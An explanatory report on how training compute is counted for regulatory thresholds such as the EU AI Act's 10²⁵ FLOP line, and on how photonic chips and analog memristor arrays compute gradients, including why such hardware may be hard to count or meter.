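# Analog and photonic AI training hardware under compute thresholds and chip metering

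## How training compute is counted and why rules rely on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers normally use for fractions. Since 2023, lawmakers have used fixed levels of training compute, called compute thresholds, to decide which models deserve special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs.

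Large training runs today use digital chips, mainly graphics processors (GPUs), whose operations are easy to count. Engineers are also building chips that train neural networks using continuous quantities such as current or voltage (analog accelerators) or light (photonic accelerators). In these devices, much of the arithmetic happens as a physical process, without separate steps to count. Whether existing and proposed rules would still cover a training run on such hardware depends first on what the rules count.

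### What a training run computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training is the search for good values for these weights. Large models have billions of weights, but a network with three is enough to show how training works.

Let the network take two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to get an intermediate value h, and multiplies h by a third weight to get the output y:

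h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂  and  y = w₃h

(Real networks also apply a simple non-linear function between layers, which adds almost nothing to the count.) Suppose the weights are 0.5, 1 and 3 and the inputs are 2 and 1. Then h is 2 and y is 6. This calculation, from inputs to output, is the forward pass. If the right answer in the training data is 5, the output is too high by 1. The error, measured as half the square of that gap, is 0.5.

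To reduce the error, one has to know how it responds to each weight. The set of these responses is the gradient. The crudest way to find it is to change one weight slightly and run the forward pass again. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the error from 0.5 to about 0.506, six times the change in the weight, so the gradient for w₁ is about 6. Perturbation training, which some unconventional hardware uses, refines this method. Running a separate forward pass for every weight would be impractical in a model with billions of weights.

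The standard method, backpropagation, computes the whole gradient in one sweep from the output back to the inputs. It starts with the gap at the output, which is 1. The gradient for w₃ is this gap times h, the value w₃ multiplied, so 1 × 2 = 2. Multiplying the gap by w₃ itself gives the error signal at h, 1 × 3 = 3. Multiplying that signal by each input gives gradients of 6 for w₁ and 3 for w₂. The gradient for w₁ matches the result from the nudge.

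The weight update then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.44, 0.97 and 2.98, and the same inputs now produce about 5.51, roughly half as far from the right answer as before. Training repeats this over a very large number of examples, usually adding up the gradients of a batch before each update. For a language model, the unit of data is the token, which is a word or part of a word.

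### Six operations per weight per token

In the forward pass, the network multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running sum. This is called a multiply-accumulate, and by convention it counts as two operations. In the backward pass, each weight takes part in two more multiply-accumulates. One computes the weight's gradient by multiplying the error signal by the value from the forward pass and adding the product to the total for the batch. The other carries the error further back by multiplying the error signal by the weight and adding the product to the signals that arrive along other connections. Each weight therefore takes six operations, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

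The same result follows for a whole layer at once. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats a layer as a table of weights with p rows and m columns. Passing n tokens through it takes 2npm operations. Backpropagation needs two further table multiplications of the same size, so training takes 6npm, and since pm is the number of weights, the cost is six operations per weight per token. Over a full run,

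training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

The research institute Epoch AI counted the operations in small networks layer by layer and checked the counts with profiling software. The backward pass took twice as many operations as the forward pass in every layer except the first, where the two took the same number because there is no earlier layer to receive an error signal. (In the three-weight example, w₁ and w₂ are in this position.) This exception hardly affects the total for a deep network, which has many other layers, and the weight update affects it even less. The update takes 2 operations per weight in its simplest form and about 18 with the popular Adam method, but it happens only once per batch, and batches are now very large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports batches of up to 94.4 million tokens.

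The rule omits part of attention, the operation in which a language model compares each token with others in the same text, because that part involves no weights. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that the omitted part is a small fraction of the compute for short texts. Its share grows with text length, but for a large model of standard design it equals the rest of the compute only at around 64,000 tokens.

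A second adjustment concerns models that use only some of their weights at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through a few of many parallel sub-networks, so only the active weights do any arithmetic. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) accordingly states the rule in terms of active weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much hangs on this. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and its developers trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The sum is

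6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting all 1.6 trillion weights would give a figure about 33 times as high. The correct figure is 3 per cent below the European threshold, too close for a rule of thumb to establish which side the model falls on. It also covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, and later phases can use substantial compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion active weights and 23.8 trillion tokens for Beam, an open-weight model from the US company Reflection, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. That estimate leaves out the four weeks of reinforcement learning that the developers then ran on some 10,500 GPUs. Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold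 each year since 2020.

The multiplier of six describes backpropagation, which uses two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. It does not automatically apply to analog or photonic training runs that get their gradients another way. If a chip produces gradients through a physical process, that process replaces some or all of the four backward operations, and perturbation training has no backward pass.

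All these figures are amounts of compute. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a GPU with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at that peak for a week. A slower chip can reach the same total by running longer. Thresholds for models use the amount of compute, while export controls on chips use a score based on speed.

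### Why regulators chose training compute

A government that tried to regulate dangerous capabilities directly would often learn of them too late. They tend to come to light only after training, or even after release, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Developers can calculate training compute before the run begins by applying the formula to the planned model size and amount of data. Heim and Koessler add that developers already have reasons to do this, since they must plan budgets and reserve chips.

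Compute is also expensive, so thresholds based on it leave out small players. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments and assuming a rental price they admit is optimistic. Universities and most start-ups do not spend that much on a single run. A third party can also partly verify how much compute was used, because the company that owns the data centre can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model.

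Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Lower prediction error tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these links is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, suitable as a first filter that triggers closer study. According to Epoch AI, the proxy has weakened since the AI Act was drafted, because developers now get much of their models' ability from methods other than pre-training. *Beyond Training* (2026) still finds thresholds useful for identifying models at the training stage.

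Heim and Koessler give another reason to rely on compute, which is that a threshold is hard to evade. With the architecture and algorithm fixed, they argue, a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability. This is persuasive about developers who do less computing, but it does not apply to a developer who does just as much on unusual hardware whose operations fall outside the definition or are not counted. Their own definition would avoid part of this problem because it includes integer, floating-point and any other operations, and they note that floating-point arithmetic could lose its current dominance. Statutory definitions may be narrower.

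A reporting duty requires a developer whose training run crosses the threshold to notify an authority and, in many versions, to share safety-test results and describe its security measures. A chip meter, still largely a proposal, would be built into the chip or its firmware to record or attest the chip's use, so an authority wouldn't have to rely only on what the developer reports.

### Digital and analog computation

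A digital chip stores every number as a string of bits, each a voltage that the circuit treats as either high or low. To multiply two numbers, the chip switches a fixed arrangement of transistors in time with a clock, and the same inputs always give the same result. Each operation is therefore a discrete event, and one can calculate how many a program requires.

An analog device represents a number by the size of a physical quantity. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, which is how easily it lets current pass. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance a weight, the current is their product. Currents add where wires meet, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 resistors performs a million multiplications and the matching additions at once as the currents settle. Photonic devices can do similar calculations with light. A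 partly transparent element multiplies the brightness of a beam by the fraction it lets through, and a detector adds up the beams that fall on it.

An engineer may fairly count the grid's work as equivalent to two million digital operations, but the number depends on the conventions used to translate analog work into digital terms. Analog computation is also less accurate, because noise makes the results vary slightly from one run to the next. To exchange numbers with the digital circuits around it, an analog chip normally needs converters that turn digits into signals and back.

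Training compute is straightforward to count on a GPU cluster because the operations are discrete, the chips are standard products with many buyers, and the manufacturer publishes each chip's peak speed in a datasheet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, multiplies four numbers: how many chips were used, their peak speed, how long they ran, and the share of peak speed they achieved, typically 20 to 60 per cent for language models.

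Epoch AI estimates from model size and training data that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak near 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At an assumed 40 per cent of peak, the cluster would need about 67 days to do that much arithmetic, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for leading models. An outsider can thus use a few public facts to estimate the total in two ways, from the model and its data or from the hardware and training time. At least the hardware estimate is much harder for a novel analog chip, which has no standard datasheet and no agreed meaning for "peak operations per second".

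### Three ways to fall outside the rules

A training run on analog or photonic hardware could escape regulation if a statute sets its threshold in floating-point operations and a court reads that phrase literally. Gradients computed with light may then add nothing to the legal total, even if an engineer could easily estimate the equivalent number of digital operations.

A training run could also escape the rule because nobody can count its compute. The statute plainly applies in this case, but neither the developer nor the regulator has an accepted way to convert a physical process into a number they can compare with the 10²⁵ threshold. Two honest engineers might therefore disagree about whether the same run exceeds it.

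The hardware may also be neither listed nor metered. Export controls cover only chips that fit their technical descriptions, and metering works only on chips whose makers have built in a meter. A developer could buy and use an accelerator that meets neither condition without any authority noticing, even if the law covers the training run and there is an agreed way to count its compute. The developer would still have to report the run, but the authority would have only the developer's word for it.

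## How photonic chips compute gradients with light

In photonic training experiments, light does part of the arithmetic and digital electronics do the rest. The split matters to anyone counting the operations in a training run, because only the digital part has discrete steps to count. Backpropagation uses three multiply-accumulates for each weight. Some experiments perform two of them with light, and others perform all three. Still others omit the backward pass.

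### Multiplying and adding with light

The simplest optical multiplier is an attenuator, an element with adjustable transparency. A row of attenuators, with photodetectors that turn the light into electric currents, produces the weighted sum that a unit in a neural network computes before its non-linear step.

Weights and errors are often negative, but light cannot have negative brightness. The usual remedy is to split the light between two paths, each ending at a detector, and subtract the second detector's current from the first's. The weight is negative when more light takes the second path.

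An interferometer exploits the wave nature of light. It splits a beam in two, delays one half by a fraction of a wavelength and brings the halves together at a junction with two exits. The delay determines how the light divides between the exits, so an adjustable delay acts as an adjustable weight. Engineers arrange many interferometers in a mesh, where each one mixes the light of two neighbouring channels. Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues (2026), in *Metadevices that compute*, a review of computing with waves, explain why such meshes can represent any layer of weights. Every table of weights is the product of three simpler tables. The outer two only redistribute light among the channels, which a mesh can do. The middle one scales each channel separately, which takes one attenuator per channel. (Attenuators cannot amplify, so the weights may need scaling down first.)

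A microring is a looped channel for light, a few hundredths of a millimetre across, beside a straight channel. It draws off the colours of light whose waves fit a whole number of times around the loop. Warming the ring shifts those colours slightly, so that light of the original colour goes partly into the ring and partly straight on. Each input can therefore travel along a shared channel in its own colour. One ring per colour sets that input's weight, and one pair of detectors adds up the results.

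All these devices are linear, so two layers in a row can do nothing that a single layer could not. A useful network needs a non-linear step, the activation function, between layers. Backpropagation also needs the slope of that function, which determines how much of the error passes back through each unit. For years, the lack of an optical circuit for the slope was the main obstacle to photonic backpropagation.

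### The Nokia Bell Labs chip

In *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (2025), Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim of Nokia Bell Labs put both the activation and its slope on one silicon chip, made by a commercial foundry. To their knowledge, theirs was the first integrated photonic network to run backpropagation end to end. *Nature* published the work in 2026 without "deep" and "end-to-end" in the title.

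In the preprint, the network has two inputs, eight hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit has a weight for each input, and the output has a weight for each hidden unit, which makes 16 + 8 = 24 weights. Write x for the inputs, W₁ and W₂ for the two tables of weights and f for the activation. The forward pass is

z₁ = W₁x,  a₁ = f(z₁),  z₂ = W₂a₁,  y = f(z₂)

If t is the right answer and f′ the slope of f, the errors of the two layers are

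δ₂ = (y − t) f′(z₂)  and  δ₁ = (W₂ᵀδ₂) ⊙ f′(z₁)

The raised T turns the table on its side, so that it carries signals from the output to the hidden units, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each weight then moves by a step size η, times the error at its output end, times the signal at its input end:

W₂ → W₂ − η δ₂a₁ᵀ  and  W₁ → W₁ − η δ₁xᵀ

The step size was 0.05 throughout. Apart from the activation, this is the same procedure as in the three-weight network.

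For f, the chip uses an approximation of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is therefore 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The same kind of modulator can produce both the ReLU and its slope. It blocks most of the light at rest and lets more through as its drive signal rises. With a low-gain amplifier, the modulator opens gradually, and its output follows the ramp of the ReLU. With a high-gain amplifier, even a small positive input opens it fully, which produces the slope's jump from 0 to 1. The chip uses low gain in its forward path and high gain in its separate backward path, with nominally identical modulators in both.

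A training step begins when a microcontroller, a small digital computer on the circuit board that drives the chip, reads a pair of inputs from its memory. Converters turn the inputs and the weights into voltages. Light passes through the hidden layer's attenuators, and detectors produce the eight sums z₁. The microcontroller stores these sums and sends them back to the chip to drive the eight activation modulators. Light from the modulators carries a₁ directly to the output weights, and a detector circuit produces z₂.

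The microcontroller then applies the last activation itself and calculates the difference between the output and the target. It loads the stored sums into the backward path, where the chip computes the slope at the output and multiplies it by this difference to get δ₂. The chip then multiplies δ₂ by the eight output weights, and the results by the eight slopes of the hidden layer, to get δ₁.

According to the abstract, all linear and non-linear computation takes place on the photonic chip, but in the description of the experiment, the microcontroller computes the output activation and the error measure. The microcontroller probably also multiplies error by signal to get each weight's gradient, since Ashtiani and colleagues describe no optical circuit for this step. If so, light performs two of the three multiply-accumulates. The board and the chip also exchange many signals for so small a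 network, with 64 converter channels leading to the chip and 45 signals read back.

The team first trained the chip on XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is a standard test because a network without a hidden layer cannot solve it. The team repeated the training several times from random starting weights near zero, and each time the chip's outputs for the two answers ended up clearly separated.

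In the second task, the chip had to sort 200 random points in a square into two classes, with diagonally opposite quarters belonging to the same class. It trained on 50 of the points for 40 epochs (passes through the training data). Its best accuracy was 92.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The more telling result comes from five trials, each with different starting weights. When the team trained the network in software and copied the weights to the chip, accuracy varied widely from trial to trial. When they trained it on the chip, accuracy was steady and about as high as that of a purely digital network of the same shape. Manufacturing flaws explain the difference. Devices built to the same design differed by up to 0.273 in the weight they produced, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the chip measures the effect of these flaws and corrects for them, whereas a simulation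 of ideal devices leaves them out. Five trials with 24 weights are weak evidence about large networks, but they show why engineers want on-chip training even where a digital computer could easily do the calculations.

### One array for all three multiplications

In *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient product with light as well. Their chip is a 16 by 16 array of weight cells made of lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties change with voltage. It represents each signed number by the difference between two colours of light.

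Suppose the input is 0.5, encoded as a brightness of 0.75 in the first colour and 0.25 in the second, and the weight is −0.4. The weight cell sends 30 per cent of the first colour and 70 per cent of the second to one detector, and the rest of each to another. The first detector receives 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4 and the second receives 0.6. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.2, which is the product of 0.5 and −0.4.

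Errors and gradients can be positive or negative. The array handles both signs, so it can do every multiplication in backpropagation. For the forward pass, the controller loads the weights into the cells and the data into the inputs. To carry the error back, it loads the transposed weights and feeds in the errors. To compute a gradient, it puts one factor, such as the error, on the input and the other in a weight cell, and the detectors return the product. The chip also computes the activation, its slope and the output error by choosing which colour carries the signal and how bright that colour is.

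The team trained a network with two inputs, sixteen hidden units and one output on a noisy version of XOR. After 80 epochs on 200 samples, it classified 94.0 per cent correctly. They measured this in a single run on the training samples, so it shows that the loop works but not how well the network would handle new data. The electronic controller collected and summed the gradient products over the 200 samples, calculated the new weights and looked up the voltage for each.

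The same chip ran the matrix multiplications of BERT-mini, a small language model with four layers, one 16 by 16 block at a time. On the chip, the model sorted news articles into four categories with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 93.0 per cent for the electronic version. The chip performed only inference, using weights already trained, and electronics handled the non-linear steps. Ren and colleagues trained only one network on the chip, the XOR classifier, which has 48 weights and 17 biases (adjustable constants added to the sums).

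### Light that travels backward

Both chips feed the error in as a new set of inputs. An older idea is to send the error backward through the optics that carried the forward signal. Light can retrace its path, so a signal that enters a mesh at the outputs is multiplied by the transposed matrix, Wᵀ, as backpropagation requires.

Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2018 to obtain the gradient itself this way. The gradient for an adjustable delay in the mesh depends on the product of two light fields at that spot, one from the forward signal and one from the backward error signal. A detector measures only brightness, which is the square of the field. But since

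(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab,

three measurements are enough. With fields of 3 and 2, the brightness is 9 for the first alone, 4 for the second alone and 25 for both together. Subtracting 9 and 4 from 25 leaves 12, twice the product. Real light fields also have a phase, so in the third measurement the forward signal enters together with a reversed copy of the backward one. The number of measurements is the same however many delays the mesh has, because all of them can be read at once.

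In *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks* (2023), Pai, Sun and colleagues ran backpropagation for a three-layer network on a four-port silicon mesh. They read the light at points along the mesh with a near-infrared camera, as Laser Focus World's *Photonic neural network chip makes calculations a breeze* reported, and the network performed comparably to a digital one. The optics performed only the linear operations. Ashtiani and colleagues point out that the chip held the weights of a single layer, so a deeper network had to reuse it, and a digital computer calculated the activation and its slope between uses.

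Spall, Guo and Lvovsky (2023; journal version 2025), in *Training neural networks with end-to-end optical backpropagation*, closed that gap with a cell of warm rubidium vapour. Their network occupies an optical table instead of a chip. The weights are patterns on spatial light modulators, which are liquid-crystal screens that alter light pixel by pixel. Cylindrical lenses add up the products.

The vapour provides the activation. It absorbs most of a weak beam, but a strong beam excites so many atoms that the vapour becomes more transparent, so the response to the forward signal is non-linear. The backward beam has no more than about 2 per cent of the forward beam's maximum power, which is too weak to change the vapour, so the forward beam determines what fraction of the backward light passes through. Over the range of signals that matter in training, this fraction is nearly proportional to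 the slope of the activation, and the constant can be absorbed into the step size. The backward light is therefore multiplied by the slope as it passes through the vapour, without conversion to electronics.

The network had three inputs (one a constant), five hidden units and two outputs. The team trained it on three sets of 400 points with differently shaped boundaries, for 16 to 30 epochs each. On the set with a ring-shaped boundary, accuracy on separate validation points rose to 100 per cent. Weights trained in a digital model of the apparatus performed visibly worse when the team transferred them to the apparatus itself, as also happened on the Nokia chip.

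Here too, the "end-to-end" training relied on a computer. Cameras recorded the signals and errors, and the computer calculated the error at the output, multiplied errors by signals to form the gradients, applied the Adam update and rewrote the screens. It also had to combine three measurements in each step to remove stray light from the glowing vapour. Spall and colleagues argue that optics could also calculate the output error and form the gradient products, using two beams overlapped in a criss-cross pattern on a detector with many pixels for the products, but they did not build this.

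Fully forward mode training, which Xue and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids the delicate task of aligning a backward beam with a forward one. In a suitably symmetric optical system, an error signal that enters at the front undergoes the same transformation as one that enters at the back. The data and the errors can therefore both travel forward, and the two measured fields give the gradient. This is still essentially backpropagation, because a second pass carries the error through the weights.

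### Training by perturbation

Perturbation training needs no second pass of that kind. To avoid a separate measurement for every weight, the usual method changes all of them at once, each up or down at random. The three-weight network shows why this works. Its gradients were 6, 3 and 2. Suppose the first and third weights go up by 0.001 and the second goes down by 0.001. The error then changes by about

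6 × 0.001 − 3 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.001 = 0.005.

Dividing this by each weight's own change gives estimates of 5, −5 and 5. These are poor because each estimate also includes the effects of the other two weights. Those effects have random signs, so they cancel out over many measurements. Averaged over all eight combinations of increases and decreases, the estimates are 6, 3 and 2. Individual estimates are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of weights, so a large network needs many measurements or many small steps. Spall and colleagues therefore consider perturbation methods inferior to backpropagation, especially for deep networks.

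The method is attractive because it treats the hardware as a black box, requiring no optical slope, transposed weights or model of the device. In *Fully analog end-to-end online training*, Guo, Aadhi and colleagues (2025) used it on a silicon microring chip to train one layer with two inputs and two weights. For each batch of 100 samples, the system measured the error, perturbed both weights and measured the error again.

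When a straight line separated the two classes, the system exceeded 90 per cent accuracy and settled in under 100 seconds. When the boundary was curved, it exceeded 80 per cent. A shift of 2 °C can alter the effective weights of such a chip by up to half, but because the system trained continuously, its accuracy recovered quickly each time the team changed the temperature by that amount. A larger network, with 210 weights, exists only in simulation. It reached 97.9 per cent accuracy, about the same as conventional training in software, but took 8,000 epochs.

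Guo and colleagues describe the whole training process as analog, yet their apparatus included an FPGA, a configurable digital chip. The FPGA supplied the inputs through converters, digitised the outputs and, in the harder task, applied the non-linear function. It also communicated with the laboratory instruments that set the ring voltages. The apparatus had no evident analog circuit for calculating the error or storing the update, so digital electronics presumably did both. *Nature Communications* published the work under a new title, *Analog end-to-end adaptive training*, without the word "fully".

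Designers can also combine the two approaches. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) proposes training a network by backpropagation on a digital computer, then using perturbation to correct for the real chip's flaws. The design has 1,796 adjustable parameters and recognises handwritten digits with up to 94.49 per cent accuracy, but only in simulation, because nobody has made the chip yet. Most of the training would be ordinary digital computation, and a compute threshold would apply to that part as it does now.

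### What stays digital

In these experiments, electronics hold each weight as a voltage or a pixel setting and change it at every update, because light crosses the apparatus in a fraction of a microsecond and leaves nothing behind. In the experiments whose control systems are described in detail, digital equipment also supplies the training examples. A digital controller could therefore record how many weights the network has and how many examples it has processed, the two quantities required for an architecture-based count, even though the optical multiplications leave no such record.

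This could change if engineers moved more of the loop into analog hardware, as Spall and colleagues suggest. The gradient is the hardest part to move. In an array of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the forward pass needs only about 2,000 signals to enter or leave, and carrying the error back takes about as many. But the gradient consists of a million numbers, one per weight. If each has to pass through a converter to a digital controller, much of the benefit of computing with light disappears. Some analog electronic chips avoid this problem by storing and updating each weight in the device that multiplies by it, but the photonic systems below have no such memory.

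| System | Done in light | Done in digital electronics | Where the weights are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pai and colleagues, silicon mesh | Forward and backward passes through the linear layers; interference that reveals the gradient | Activation and its slope | Electrically set delays in the mesh |
| Spall and colleagues, optical table | Forward pass; hidden activation; error carried back, including the slope | Output error, gradient products, weight update | Pixels of two liquid-crystal modulators, written by a computer |
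| Ashtiani and colleagues, Nokia Bell Labs chip | Weighted sums; hidden activation; slopes; layer errors | Output activation, error measure, storage of intermediate sums, weight update; probably gradient products | Microcontroller memory, applied as voltages through converters |
| Guo and colleagues, microring chip | Weighted sum, with and without perturbation | Input data, non-linear function; probably error and weight update | Voltages on the rings, set by laboratory instruments |
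| Ren and colleagues, lithium niobate array | Forward pass, activation and slope, output error, error carried back, individual gradient products | Adding up the gradients, weight update, voltage look-up | Controller, applied as voltages on the weight cells |

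## How analog electronic arrays train in memory

Unlike a photonic chip, an analog electronic array stores every weight in the component that multiplies by it. In principle, it can also update all its weights at once, in place, without ever producing the gradient as a list of numbers. IBM researchers described the full scheme in 2016, but suitable devices have proved hard to make, and many published training results still come from simulations.

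### The crossbar

The array is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a device at each crossing. The device is usually a memristor, a resistor whose conductance changes under a strong voltage pulse and then stays roughly constant, even without power. In the common hafnium-oxide type, a thin conducting filament runs through an insulating layer, and pulses build it up or wear it away. A weaker voltage reads the conductance without changing it.

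Take a grid of two rows and two columns with these conductances, in microsiemens (µS):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 20 | 40 |

Suppose the inputs are 0.2 volts on row 1 and 0.1 volts on row 2. By Ohm's law, the top left device passes 0.2 × 30 = 6 microamperes, and the one below it passes 0.1 × 20 = 2 microamperes. Both currents flow into column 1, where they add up to 8 microamperes by Kirchhoff's current law. Column 2 delivers 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 6 microamperes.

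Conductance cannot be negative, so designers represent each weight by the difference between the conductances of two devices. If every device in the grid is paired with a second device fixed at 20 µS, and the circuit subtracts the second device's current from the first's, the weights become +10 and −10 in row 1 and 0 and +20 in row 2. The outputs are then 2 and 0.

### Two reads and an update

That calculation is the forward pass. For the backward pass, the same grid takes the errors as voltages on its columns, and the currents on its rows equal the errors multiplied by the transposed weights. With errors of 0.1 and −0.2, row 1 delivers 10 × 0.1 + (−10) × (−0.2) = 3, and row 2 delivers 0 × 0.1 + 20 × (−0.2) = −4.

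Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Silicon*, a survey of physical neural networks, that physical systems generally have no backward pass of their own. The crossbar does have one, but using it requires extra circuits to read the array in reverse and memory to store the signals of the forward pass, as Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) note in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*.

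The weight update is harder, because an array of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 16.8 million separate products of input and error. *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (Gokmen and Vlasov, 2016) proposes letting the devices compute them all simultaneously. Circuits at the edge of the array turn each input and each error into a series of randomly timed pulses, with more pulses for larger numbers. Each pulse has half the voltage needed to change a device, so a device's conductance moves by one small step only when pulses on its row and column coincide.

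In the example, the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 and the errors are 0.1 and −0.2. Row 1 carries a pulse in 40 per cent of the time slots and row 2 in 20 per cent, while column 1 carries one in 20 per cent and column 2 in 40 per cent. Pulses coincide at the top left device in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 per cent of slots, at the top right in 16 per cent, at the bottom left in 4 per cent and at the bottom right in 8 per cent. These frequencies are proportional to the sizes of the products of the inputs and errors, although no circuit has calculated those products.

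The polarity of the pulses sets the direction of the conductance change. Column 1 has a positive error, so its conductances go down, and those in column 2 go up. With steps of 0.1 µS, the average total changes over 100 slots are −0.8 and +1.6 µS in row 1 and −0.4 and +0.8 µS in row 2.

In Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations, ten slots per update worked as well as exact multiplication. They calculated that updating a 4,096 by 4,096 array would take 20 nanoseconds, and a larger array would need no more pulses. Only about 8,000 signals would cross the edge of the array. Digital circuits there would still apply the activation function and its slope.

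### Why real devices spoil the update

Gokmen and Vlasov also worked out how good the devices would have to be. They simulated a network that classifies MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and accepted a rise in its error rate from 2.0 to 2.3 per cent. Within that limit, the size of a step could vary randomly from pulse to pulse with a standard deviation as large as 150 per cent of its average. But a device needed at least 600 steps between its lowest and highest conductance, and its upward and downward steps had to match within 5 per cent.

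That last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose each upward pulse raises a device's conductance by 0.8 of the intended step and each downward pulse lowers it by 1.2. Ten pulses in each direction should cancel, but they leave the conductance four steps too low. Typically, the upward steps shrink relative to the downward ones as the conductance rises. The two are equal at one value, called the symmetry point, and updates that should cancel pull the weight toward it. Training constantly produces such updates because individual examples push a weight in opposite directions even when it has reached its best value.

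Gokmen and Haensch (2020), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, express the problem as an equation. If g is the gradient and η the step size, the hardware performs

w → w − η g F(w) − η |g| G(w),

where F is the average of the upward and downward steps, relative to the intended one, and G is half the amount by which the downward step exceeds the upward. In the example, F is 1 and G is 0.2. The last term contains only the size of the gradient, so it pushes the same way whether the weight ought to rise or fall. In their simulation, this raised the error rate on MNIST from 2 to about 15 per cent.

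The equation also helps clarify whether a device's steps must be equal in size, on which the literature is less clear. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, a review of memristor technology, recommends devices whose steps stay nearly the same size over the whole range. According to Gokmen and Haensch, unequal steps do little harm as long as the upward and downward steps change together, because G is then zero and F only changes the learning speed. Equal steps do matter for devices that can move gradually in only one direction, such as phase-change memory.

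Real devices also have too few steps. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, measured 32 memristors made at IBM and found an average of 22 steps under identical pulses, against the 600 in the original specification. They could set the same devices to 35 distinct levels, but only by checking and correcting the conductance after each pulse, which took about 89 pulses per device. This checking loses the speed of the parallel update. *In Situ Quantization with Memory‐Transistor Transfer Unit Based on Electrochemical Random‐Access Memory* describes designs for networks with binary weights that instead keep high-precision copies of the weights on a digital processor.

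Conductances also drift. Ten minutes after programming, neighbouring levels in the IBM devices overlapped by almost 10 per cent on average. Renaudineau and colleagues obtained more stable states by only wearing the filament away, in small steps. After 90 days, the conductance of 90.7 per cent of 3,456 devices had changed by less than 3 µS, within a range of 16 to 100 µS. But each device eventually reaches the bottom of its range and needs a reset.

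Finally, writing wears devices out. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they endure roughly a million to a billion write cycles but can be read practically without limit. Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations updated the weights after every training example, which would mean trillions of updates for a large language model. That count overstates the wear, because many updates would cause no coincidence at a given device and small steps cause less wear than full rewrites. Renaudineau and colleagues applied 1.5 million small pulses to each of four devices, with a reset after every 5,000, and the steps kept their useful shape. Even so, endurance is a serious constraint on long training runs.

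### The Tiki-Taka algorithms

Gokmen and Haensch changed the training algorithm so that it does not require symmetric devices. Their algorithm, Tiki-Taka, splits each table of weights between two arrays, A and C. Array A collects the gradients, while array C holds most of the weight and changes slowly.

Before training, alternating up and down pulses bring every device in A to its symmetry point. The controller copies that conductance to the device's reference partner, so the symmetry point represents zero. Each training example then triggers a forward read, a backward read and a coincident-pulse update, as before, except that the update goes to A. At intervals, the controller reads one column of A and adjusts the same column of C in proportion.

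The asymmetry now helps the algorithm. If a weight in C is wrong, the gradients from successive examples mostly agree and push the corresponding entry in A away from zero. Once the weight is right, the gradients cancel on average, the asymmetry draws the entry in A back to zero, and C stops changing. In simulation, the error rate with asymmetric devices fell from about 15 per cent to about 2 per cent, as good as ordinary digital training. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, Tiki-Taka converges exactly to a point where the gradient is zero, while the plain method does not reach one.

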